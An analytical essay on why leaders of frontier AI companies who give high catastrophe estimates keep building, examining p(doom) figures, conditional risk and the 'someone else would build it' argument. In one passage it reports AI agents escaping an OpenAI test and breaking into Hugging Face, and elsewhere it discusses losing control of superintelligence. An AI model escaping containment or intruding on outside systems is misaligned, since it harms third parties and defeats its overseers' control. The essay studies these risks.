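# Why AI company leaders who warn of catastrophe keep building frontier systems

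## What the leaders have said and what they are building

A handful of companies build frontier systems, the AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The best known are OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, led by Demis Hassabis; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. All four companies keep building more capable systems, though their leaders have said publicly that AI could end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or lasting harm on the scale of a civilization. Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, and Musk has given estimates as high as 20%.

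People in the field had known about this apparent contradiction for years. It drew wide public attention in September 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning of extinction, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios wrote in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

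### Three terms

P(doom) is an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society, and nobody has a scientific way to work out the odds. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

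The fears are that people might turn very capable AI into a weapon, or might lose control of the AI itself. The main defence against losing control is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains why alignment is hard. Developers create a modern model through an automated training process that sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights, rather than by writing its behaviour as code that someone could correct. Nobody can then edit those weights to give the model a chosen goal, or say with certainty how it would act in situations unlike its training. The paper argues for governments to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task),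 so it is not a neutral source. But scientists inside the companies accept part of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that it was "becoming increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable" AI is, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors. Each generation would speed up development of the next, while the people who test the models would work no faster than before. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He used stronger language in September 2026, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer,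 mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

### What the companies are building

OpenAI presented its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, at a press conference on 3 September 2026. According to a Reuters chronology in the Cyprus Mail, the company admitted there that it was less and less able to control or even monitor the systems it was developing, and moments later its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs all mental work at human level.) OpenAI released Astra without delay and was soon considering a funding round at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

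Karpf, a critic of Anthropic, called it the current winner of the race in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), with two profitable quarters in a row and a claimed market of $30 trillion to show investors before it sells shares to the public. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. xAI has raised $20 billion for infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated in May 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2030. A year later he told an audience at Stanford that the technology was advancing about ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns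 AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026).

### The record of statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) lists leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic among them, along with Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who repeated in August 2026 that the risk was "not zero" and dismissed exact figures as "just guessing". The statement gives no probability of extinction and does not commit its signatories to any particular action.

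The leaders gave their probability estimates separately, and several are milder in their original context than in later reports. Amodei gave his 25% in September 2025, when asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated. Axios' *Amodei on AI* quotes him as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The reporters defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei did not say that. His older range of 10% to 25%, as Scher and colleagues quote it, was for something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which includes disasters that most people survive. In June 2025 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* had already presented that range, along with Musk's figure, as the odds that AI "wipes away our species".

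A year after his 25% estimate, Amodei had moved from a single number to a conditional estimate. He told CNN on 12 September 2026 that he preferred to give a very low chance if the industry takes the right path and a higher one if it does not (quoted in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticized "doomerism" as a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk, but he also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

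Musk's figure has hardly changed. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* reports that he gave 10% to 20% in March 2025 and again in an interview with The Economist, which charliepgarcia (2026), in *Elon Musk on AI*, dates to 23 July 2026. The interview is weaker evidence because, according to 赵's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese report of the same conversation, the interviewer supplied the range and Musk let it stand. She then asked whether he would board a rocket that had a 10% to 20% chance of exploding and killing him, and he said yes. In TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz says that Musk gave him the same odds, but this is second-hand. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported that when Musk was asked at a conference in September whether everyone would be dead within ten years, he joked that we will all die some day anyway.

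Altman has been the most reluctant of the three to put a number on the risk. He once called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line that Scher and colleagues quote. But TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that he thought AI probably would not kill everyone. Six weeks later, responding to a number that other people had put forward, he told Fortune that a 10% chance of "killing everybody by the end of the decade" was unacceptable; The Business Times' *‘Ill-advised moment’* (2026) quotes the full sentence. CNA's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk 'unacceptable'* (2026) adds that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate.

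Altman's tone hardened after AI agents (programs that act on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OKDIARIO's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026) reports, in Spanish, that he called it the first safety incident he had felt viscerally. The incident cannot explain the whole change, since he made his reassuring remark of 30 July after it.

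Hassabis gives no number either. When asked for his p(doom) at an Axios summit in San Francisco, he said only that it was above zero and deserved very serious thought, according to *Demis Hassabis parle de « Probabilité non nulle de désastre »*, a French profile.

| Date | Speaker | Number or words | Outcome named | Occasion and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and others | No number; "a global priority" | Extinction | Joint statement; Scher and colleagues |
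| March 2025 | Musk | 10–20% | Catastrophic outcomes | IBTimes UK |
| By June 2025 | Amodei | 10–25% | Something going "catastrophically wrong" for civilization | Scher and colleagues |
| By June 2025 | Sundar Pichai, head of Google | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | p(doom), undefined | Lex Fridman's podcast; Axios |
| September 2025 | Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios AI+ DC Summit; Axios |
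| Late 2025 | Hassabis | Above zero | p(doom), undefined | Axios summit, San Francisco; *Demis Hassabis parle de « Probabilité non nulle de désastre »* |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | "little margin for error" | None specified | Talk at Stanford; The Stanford Daily |
| 23 July 2026 | Musk | 10–20%, the interviewer's figure | The end of humanity | Interview with The Economist; 赵 |
| 30 July 2026 | Altman | Declined to give one | AI wiping out humanity | TMZ |
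| 12 September 2026 | Altman | A 10% chance is "unacceptable" | "killing everybody by the end of the decade" | Interview with Fortune; The Business Times |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei | "some chance", but "not all that high" | Things going wrong | Interview with CNN; NDTV |
| September 2026 | Musk | No number | AI seizing military systems and ordering a nuclear launch | All-In Summit; Cumhuriyet |

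The outcomes in the fourth column differ so much that nobody can rank these men by how worried they are. Amodei's most concrete recent fear is yet another outcome, a much nearer economic disaster that would fall well short of extinction. He wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

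None of them proposes to stop. In September Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Altman agreed and added two days later that slowing down does not mean stopping, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes developers can build AI safely, and wrote that if Anthropic ever came to think otherwise, "we would stop".

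### Leaders who see less to fear

Other prominent figures in the industry are less alarmed or draw different conclusions. Nvidia chief Jensen Huang dismissed the idea of a pause in September 2026 and argued that progress depends on increasingly powerful systems, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which also builds frontier systems, wanted each laboratory to set its own pace, arguing that "labs face significant liability if their models cause harm" and so have a strong incentive to prevent it. His argument concerns who should restrain development, and someone could accept it and still think the danger is real. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers any p(doom) a wild guess and puts the chance of catastrophe well below that of a nuclear holocaust, Axios reported.

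Huang sees no reason to pause and he sells the chips, so his conduct is not puzzling. The puzzle is why other leaders describe the danger in grave terms and build anyway. Competing in the same market evidently does not lead every chief executive to issue warnings, since Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, does not talk as Amodei does. Position in the race might still matter. Alberto points out in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, and a company that is ahead has less to lose from a general slowdown than one trying to catch up. Yet Musk and Hassabis also backed Amodei's proposal, and by Alberto's account neither of them is in front.

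### Four candidate explanations

A leader may think that if his company stood aside, another developer would build the same system with less care. According to Scher and colleagues, Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race to superintelligence would go on without him.

A leader may also believe that the risk is real but that the benefits are worth it. Musk's answer about the rocket sounds like this, although he was speaking of risking his own life, not everyone's. Altman has rejected this idea, saying that no gamble with humanity is acceptable, as Shontell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*.

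Rationalization means that a leader sincerely believes a conclusion he has a motive to reach. Someone whose fortune, company and life's work depend on building AI might find the arguments for building it more convincing than he otherwise would, without noticing.

The remaining possibility is that the warnings are cheap talk, statements a speaker can make without losing anything or committing to anything. This suspicion was common in September 2026. Many people took Hubinger's post for "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares, and Alberto found readers who called Amodei's essay a marketing ploy.

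These explanations can all be true of one person at once, so evidence for one motive does little to rule out the others. In a single sentence of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons for building AI: not building it would deprive humanity of the benefits, or it would leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. He also runs a company that is about to sell shares, so money may have made both reasons seem stronger to him than they are. Some of his warnings may have required no sacrifice from him, even if he means every word.

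Whatever a leader's motive, a stated probability of catastrophe is ambiguous. A leader who says 25% may mean the chance of extinction or of something much milder. The estimate may apply whatever anyone does, or only if the race continues unchecked.

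## What a stated probability of catastrophe measures

A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% is reporting how strongly he believes something. He has no record of past cases to count. *What is "p(doom)"?* compares such a figure to a sports viewer's hunch that a result is 20% likely, which requires no formal model. Amodei has openly treated at least one of his forecasts as rough. In June 2026 Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked him about his prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. He replied that he had only ever meant "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be", according to the transcript *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He was talking about jobs, but his figure for catastrophe is probably no more exact.

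Readers cannot infer from a stated probability of catastrophe, even an exact one, whether the speaker thinks building is wise. Two people who both say 25% can reasonably disagree about whether their companies should keep building. They may expect different results from a slowdown, or disagree about how much of the danger comes from their own company.

### How scenarios add up to one number

An unconditional estimate averages the probability of catastrophe over all the ways AI development might go, while a conditional estimate assumes a particular circumstance, such as an unregulated race or a coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, made a conditional prediction without a number. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and in that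 case most people could die, as Axios reported. His unconditional estimate could still be low if he thought it unlikely that anyone would build superintelligence that way.

The formula that connects the two kinds of estimate is:

P(catastrophe) = P(scenario 1) × P(catastrophe | scenario 1) + P(scenario 2) × P(catastrophe | scenario 2) + …

P means "the probability of", and the vertical bar means "given". The scenarios must not overlap and must together cover every possibility, so that their probabilities add up to 1.

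Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone sees a 0.6 probability that companies and countries race each other and a 0.4 probability of a regulated slowdown. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.35 in a race and 0.10 in a slowdown. Her unconditional estimate is therefore (0.6 × 0.35) + (0.4 × 0.10) = 0.25, or 25%.

The top row of the table below shows her beliefs. The other rows show the beliefs of other invented people who would give a reporter the same answer. The last column shows how each person's estimate would change if a treaty made the slowdown 20 percentage points more likely.

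| Belief (invented) | Chance of a race | Risk in a race | Chance of a slowdown | Risk in a slowdown | Total risk | Total risk after the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slowdown helps a good deal | 60% | 35% | 40% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| A slowdown makes no difference | 60% | 25% | 40% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A slowdown helps but is unlikely | 90% | 27% | 10% | 7% | 25% | 21% |
| A race is nearly always fatal but is unlikely | 25% | 97% | 75% | 1% | 25% | 6% |

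The person in the bottom row should strongly want the treaty, because she thinks it would remove about three quarters of the danger. The person in the second row has no safety reason to want it. He might believe, for example, that there is a 25% chance alignment is impossible, in which case nobody would survive however carefully AI was developed.

Amodei's published views rule out the second row. In September 2026 he wrote that if slowing down gave developers an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment, "we could greatly reduce the risk". So he thinks the risk is much lower in a slowdown than in a race. But he didn't break down the 25% he gave a year earlier, and nobody can work out the parts from the total.

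An estimate can also depend on how the speaker expects people to respond to the danger. According to Axios, Sundar Pichai of Google argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent catastrophe. Someone who agrees with him could describe a frightening technology and still give a modest p(doom), because they are counting on a response that has not happened yet. If that modest estimate led people to relax, it would become too low.

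Two scenarios are also too few for any real decision. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how the arrival of AGI might go badly, separates the possible disasters because a measure that helps with one can make another worse. For example, letting only governments or trusted parties use frontier models might keep a dangerous model away from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power in the hands of those allowed to use them. Someone who supports such a rule judges that it lowers one risk more than it raises another, and a single p(doom) doesn't show that judgement.

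### The risk that one company can change

Whether there is a race depends on governments and several companies, but the head of one company decides only what his own company does. His p(doom) is his estimate of the overall risk of catastrophe. To choose between building and stopping, he needs two other estimates, the risk if his company builds and the risk if it stops.

The overall risk is an average of those two, weighted by how likely the company is to build. A chief executive who has a new model in training is almost certain that his company will build, so for him the overall risk is practically the same as the risk if it builds. Suppose he puts both at 25%. He might think the risk would be 28% if his company stopped, because its customers and engineers would go to a more careless rival. Building then lowers the risk by 3 points. Or he might think it would be 20%, because his company has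 been pushing everyone else to hurry, and then building adds 5 points. These numbers are invented too, but the p(doom) is 25% either way, and on the question of safety only the difference between building and stopping bears on his decision. (A full decision would also count the benefits.)

A low p(doom) doesn't show how much of the risk a leader attributes to his own company either. A leader who puts the overall risk at 2% could consistently believe that his company is responsible for most of it.

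In deciding whether Anthropic should stop, the right comparison keeps the facts about AI fixed and changes only what the company does. "The risk if it stops" can be misread as the risk someone would estimate after hearing that it had stopped. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely, so that news would be alarming even if stopping made everyone safer, because it would suggest that the company had discovered something terrible.

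Amodei does make a claim about Anthropic's effect on the risk. In June 2026, according to the summary published with the transcript of the Bloomberg interview, he said that Anthropic's actions lower the probability of civilizational collapse more than they raise it. In November he wrote that the idea behind Anthropic was that a company which built carefully could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

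This claim is much more relevant to his decision than the 25%. But he didn't say how large the reduction is, and his choice now is whether Anthropic should continue, not whether it should ever have existed. If the company stopped tomorrow, its rivals could still use the safety methods it has published, and any speeding up of the field it has already caused would remain. Anthropic could therefore have done a great deal of good since its founding and still be adding to the risk with its next model, or the other way round. Amodei acknowledges the tradeoff, writing that Anthropic has more influence on other companies when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

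### Amodei's "cosmic dice"

In the same November essay, Amodei gave his fullest answer to people who ask how he can fear AI and build it. He wrote that some of them used to imagine building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. He thought this was fundamentally wrong, because the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He wrote that the risks can never be zero, but that with the right choices "we can make them very small".

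Some of Amodei's admirers still describe his estimate as a gamble. The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture*, a newsletter account of the Bloomberg interview, called it a "25% collapse bet" and presented his decision to build anyway as a "refusal to flinch". Amodei argues that he is not making that bet, because he expects his own work to change the odds.

If he is right about that, a leader can state a high p(doom) and keep building without contradicting himself. His 25% would include futures in which other developers are careless and governments do nothing, and he would be building to make those futures less likely or less deadly. A higher number might even be a stronger reason to take part. But this does not show that Anthropic lowers the risk, since the head of a company that raised it could make the same argument.

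The argument also makes any developer who uses it answerable for part of the risk. Developers decide everything on Amodei's list of what determines that risk: the safeguards, the testing, the care in training, and the willingness to hold a model back. Some of the 25% is therefore risk that they create or fail to remove. They also cannot treat a race as outside their control, since each of them helps to set its speed.

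Amodei accepts much of this. According to Axios, he wrote in January 2026 that, after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", and admitted that this was awkward for the head of an AI company to say. In his November essay, he also says that AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. That legal standard is probably too narrow to cover everything his argument implies. A company might take excellent care with its own models while forcing its rivals to rush theirs, and a lawsuit over a rival's accident would be unlikely to hold that company liable.

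Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei hardly argues for the claim his case most depends on, that the right choices will make the risks very small. Mowshowitz agrees that careless builders can make things much worse, but he doubts that good operations and moderate caution are enough for superintelligence. He thinks Anthropic's idea of good practice is still "woefully inadequate".

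Evidence from inside Anthropic supports Mowshowitz on this central point. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, said in September 2026 that it still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios. Amodei could reply that his researchers may find a method in time, and that slowing down would give them a better chance. But then the low risk he promises depends on a discovery that nobody has made and that good intentions cannot guarantee, so the outcome is still partly a matter of chance.

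### Why two leaders' numbers are hard to compare

In March 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked Musk how real "the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity" was. Musk answered "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", within five to ten years, according to The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*. Amodei's 25%, given six months later, doesn't necessarily mean he is more worried than Musk, because he was estimating the chance of a vaguer outcome, things going "really, really badly", and set no deadline.

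Neither man said enough to show which of them is more pessimistic. The difference in outcomes alone could reverse the order of their estimates. If Amodei thought that people would survive in half of the futures that go really badly, his figure for extinction would be 12.5%, which is below the top of Musk's range. The difference in time spans could also reverse the order. If the risk were the same in every decade, 10% per decade would come to 27% over thirty years (1 − 0.9³), and 20% would come to 49%. If Amodei had thirty years in mind, Musk would then be the more pessimistic at either end of his range. But the danger might be concentrated in the years when superintelligence first appears, in which case a longer span would add little.

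The wording of the question also affects the answer. Musk gave a time frame only because Cruz asked for one, according to the Singju Post's transcript of their interview. Amodei's interviewer asked for his p(doom), which invites a single number and no time frame. Both men then assigned all the remaining probability to a wonderful future, Musk by describing the glass as 80% to 90% full. Neither left any probability for a merely disappointing future, so they may have been answering a cruder question than the one they were asked, something like whether AI will turn out well or badly.

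Musk's figure is difficult to compare even with his own earlier one. At an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). AI could go bad in many ways that involve no killer robots and take longer than ten years, so the broader outcome should be more likely, but Musk gave the same range for both. Perhaps he believes that almost every bad future is a quick annihilation, but it seems more likely that he gives 10% to 20% out of habit.

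Reporters then added their own meanings to Amodei's answer, beyond the definition of p(doom) that Axios printed. A post promoting the interview, which Windows Central reproduced, said the interviewer had asked for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". Windows Central itself wrote of "AI dooming us all", and TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called the outcome a "society-ending disaster". A society can end while most of its members live, so readers of these reports came away with different ideas of what Amodei had said.

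Lists of p(doom) figures put answers to different questions side by side. According to a footnote in Wikipedia's list, one of the estimates covers thirty years and applies only if AI is not "strongly regulated". Amodei's 25% is unconditional, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

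## The argument that someone less careful would build it anyway

When the head of an AI company says that building a frontier system makes everyone safer, he is comparing his company with the developer who would build the system if his company did not.

The full argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build the technology whatever this company does.
2. The risk of catastrophe depends on who builds it and how.
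3. This company is more careful than the developer who would take its place.
4. Its taking part does not speed up the race enough to cancel the gain.

If all four are true, the company lowers the risk by building, but the conclusion doesn't follow if any one is false. For example, if nobody else were going to build, the company could remove the danger by stopping. If alignment were impossible, even the most careful builder couldn't lower the risk.

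### How the founders of three companies used it

Altman made this argument to Musk in an email on 25 May 2015, about half a year before they launched OpenAI. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Some scientists on the original project had similarly reasoned that it would be better to build the bomb before Germany did. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

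A month later Altman explained that their laboratory would be safer because it would use the first general AI to empower individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". In November, in another email that OpenAI has published, he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. In February 2016 Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He feared concentrated power at least as much as carelessness. Neither man asked in these emails whether a new competitor would make Google move faster.

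Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls their method for lowering the overall risk a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would publish safety techniques that rivals could copy, and its good practices would attract talented people, which would put pressure on rivals to adopt similar practices. He denies that this means rushing to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one. He wrote this some six years after the founding, so it is weaker evidence than Altman's email of what the founders thought at the time.

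Musk, who had earlier left OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. He reportedly joined the AI race because he thought it would go on without him, which suggests that staying out would achieve little. But xAI would make people safer only if it were more careful than the companies already racing or made them more careful, and his reason doesn't show that it would do either.

### A calculation with invented numbers

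Nobody has measured how much a careful company lowers the risk or how much it speeds up the race, but invented numbers can show how the two effects weigh against each other. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.30 if a company stays out. If it enters, there is a 0.25 chance that its own conduct decides the outcome, and in that case the risk is 0.20. Otherwise a rival's conduct decides the outcome, and the risk is 0.30 plus *a*, the extra danger from a faster race. Then:

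Risk if the company enters = (0.25 × 0.20) + 0.75 × (0.30 + *a*) = 0.275 + 0.75*a*

Entering lowers the risk only if this comes to less than 0.30, so *a* must be below about 0.033.

| Extra danger from a faster race (*a*, invented) | Risk if the company enters | Compared with staying out (0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.275 | 0.025 lower |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.01 lower |
| 0.033 | 0.30 | About the same |
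| 0.05 | 0.3125 | 0.0125 higher |

If *a* is 0.02, the company makes the world slightly safer by entering, and if *a* is 0.05, it makes the world slightly more dangerous. In both cases its chief executive could honestly tell a reporter that the risk was about 30%. He would have trouble knowing which case he was in, because the two values differ by 3 percentage points and nobody can observe *a*. If he thought them equally likely, the expected risk of entering would be 0.30125, slightly higher than the risk of staying out.

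The limit on *a* is the company's safety advantage (here 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10) multiplied by the odds that its conduct decides the outcome (here 0.25 to 0.75, or one third), which gives about 0.033. The limit drops to about 0.017 if the advantage is only 0.05, and to about 0.011 if the advantage is 0.10 but the company has only a 0.10 chance of deciding the outcome. A small company can therefore speed up the race only slightly before it exceeds the limit, though it probably speeds it up less than a large one would.

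Amodei's Race to the Top adds a term *b*, the amount by which the company's example would lower the risk when a rival decides the outcome, by making rivals more careful. Entering then lowers the total risk if *a* − *b* is below 0.033. If *a* is 0.05, *b* must exceed about 0.017, so the company must undo at least a third of the extra danger it creates. If *a* is 0.10, it must undo at least two thirds. If the company is no more careful than its rivals, *b* must exceed *a*.

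### Will someone build it regardless?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called powerful AI "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". He considered the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". "If one company does not build it," he wrote, "others will do so nearly as fast."

The word "nearly" allows for a delay, and much of the argument depends on how long that delay would be. If Anthropic stopped, a rival might hire many of its engineers and still not do the work of both companies. Todd (2015) made a similar point about careers in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, arguing that when someone turns down a skilled job, it often goes unfilled because there is no suitable substitute.

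Amodei's proposal for chips suggests that AI is easier to hold back than his remark about the transistor implies. He wants democracies to deny authoritarian states advanced chips and the equipment to make them, which he thinks would slow those states for a few years. But whoever controls the hardware could slow developers in democracies too. As evidence that nobody will do so, he wrote that policymakers in the United States had largely rejected export controls and even modest regulation because there was so much money to be made.

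That is real evidence about the years before 2026, but his forecast is more confident than the evidence justifies. In the same essay he criticizes people who are certain that AI will turn on humanity for treating "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof. He also relies on an argument about high-level incentives when he says that nobody could persuade authoritarian governments to stop, because AI is so valuable to them and nobody could enforce a deal.

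The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. If each leader keeps building because he is sure the others will, none of them finds out whether the others would have stopped. Mowshowitz complained in *On the Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was essentially affirming his commitment to racing, "saying flat out that others will go ahead regardless".

By September, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. He was also alarmed by the recent speed of progress and by the Hugging Face incident. These reasons concern how useful or urgent a slowdown would be, and do not show that rivals had become more willing to join one. Yet Altman and Musk said within days that they agreed with him. Neither committed to a particular slowdown, but their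 statements are some evidence that the leaders had been too pessimistic about one another's willingness to slow down.

Amodei also argues that an authoritarian state would build it anyway. In January he wrote that if every company in the democracies stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", and in November he insisted that such states must not build AI first. If he is right, the democracies have a reason to keep at least some of their companies building. Anthropic has a much weaker reason to continue, because OpenAI, Google and xAI would still be building if it stopped. Amodei would have to show that the democracies would lose their lead without his company. The threat also doesn't justify going as fast as possible, since Amodei himself wrote that a lead over the autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building more carefully.

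### Is this company the careful one?

Founders are poorly placed to judge whether they are more careful than their rivals, since people tend to err in their own favour. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk told the staff that right was "on our side". Altman told him that the recruits were saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

Three weeks later, someone whose name is blacked out in the published emails warned Musk that open-sourcing AI, which OpenAI's founders were then promoting in interviews, "may increase the risk to the world". Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, replied that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AI, and Musk answered "Yup". The founders were therefore confident that they would build AI more safely than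 others before they had settled how to do so.

Several companies can correctly claim to be safer than the worst developer, even though they cannot all be safer than one another. Each should compare itself with the companies that would gain if it left the field. If Anthropic's customers and engineers would mostly go to Google DeepMind, Anthropic's leaders would overstate its safety advantage by comparing it with the most reckless lab.

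Each new "safer" company also gives the next founder a reason to start another. Altman and Musk started OpenAI to counter Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to show that a company could build more carefully, and Musk later started xAI to compete with OpenAI. A founder estimating *a* honestly has to include the later competitors that his own company trains or provokes. If every founder had judged correctly, each new company would have lowered the risk. Amodei's remark that the world was closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023 doesn't prove that any of them judged wrongly, because the danger might have grown faster without them.

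### Does taking part speed up the race?

OpenAI's early emails show how a new laboratory can put pressure on the others. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and asked to raise pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day, each member of the founding team got $100,000 more. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because he thought a much smaller figure would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Two months after the launch, he wanted to give the company "a high sense of urgency".

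If Altman's information was right, DeepMind responded to OpenAI, and a founder who ignores such reactions will set *a* too low. However, higher salaries do not prove that AI arrived sooner.

Amodei offers evidence that a careful company can improve its rivals. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. He does not name the practices in this account or estimate how much risk any of them removed. Rivals may also copy only what recruits notice. The story is a reason to think *b* is above zero, but not that it is as high as a third or two thirds of *a*.

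Both effects are probably larger for a company in the lead, as Amodei admits. He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, but less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. A company slightly behind the frontier would have less influence over how carefully its rivals build, but it would also put less pressure on them to hurry. Which position is safer depends on which effect shrinks more, and he does not compare them.

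### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 essay, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer or someone who runs a gas chamber could use the same excuse, since someone else will always be willing to do those jobs.

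Yet Glover thinks that people who judge acts by their consequences will find the excuse hard to answer. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help, he argues, following fellow philosopher David Lyons, because the question has to include the scientist's full situation. The full question is what would happen if everyone took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the answer is that nothing would change.

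Glover replies by looking for further consequences of refusing. A scientist who refuses could do useful research instead. His refusal might lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family to support may have too little influence for this to matter, but someone like Bertrand Russell could have a great deal. The head of a frontier company is much closer to Russell. If he stopped and explained why, rivals and legislators would notice. A leader who says only that someone else would build it leaves out that effect.

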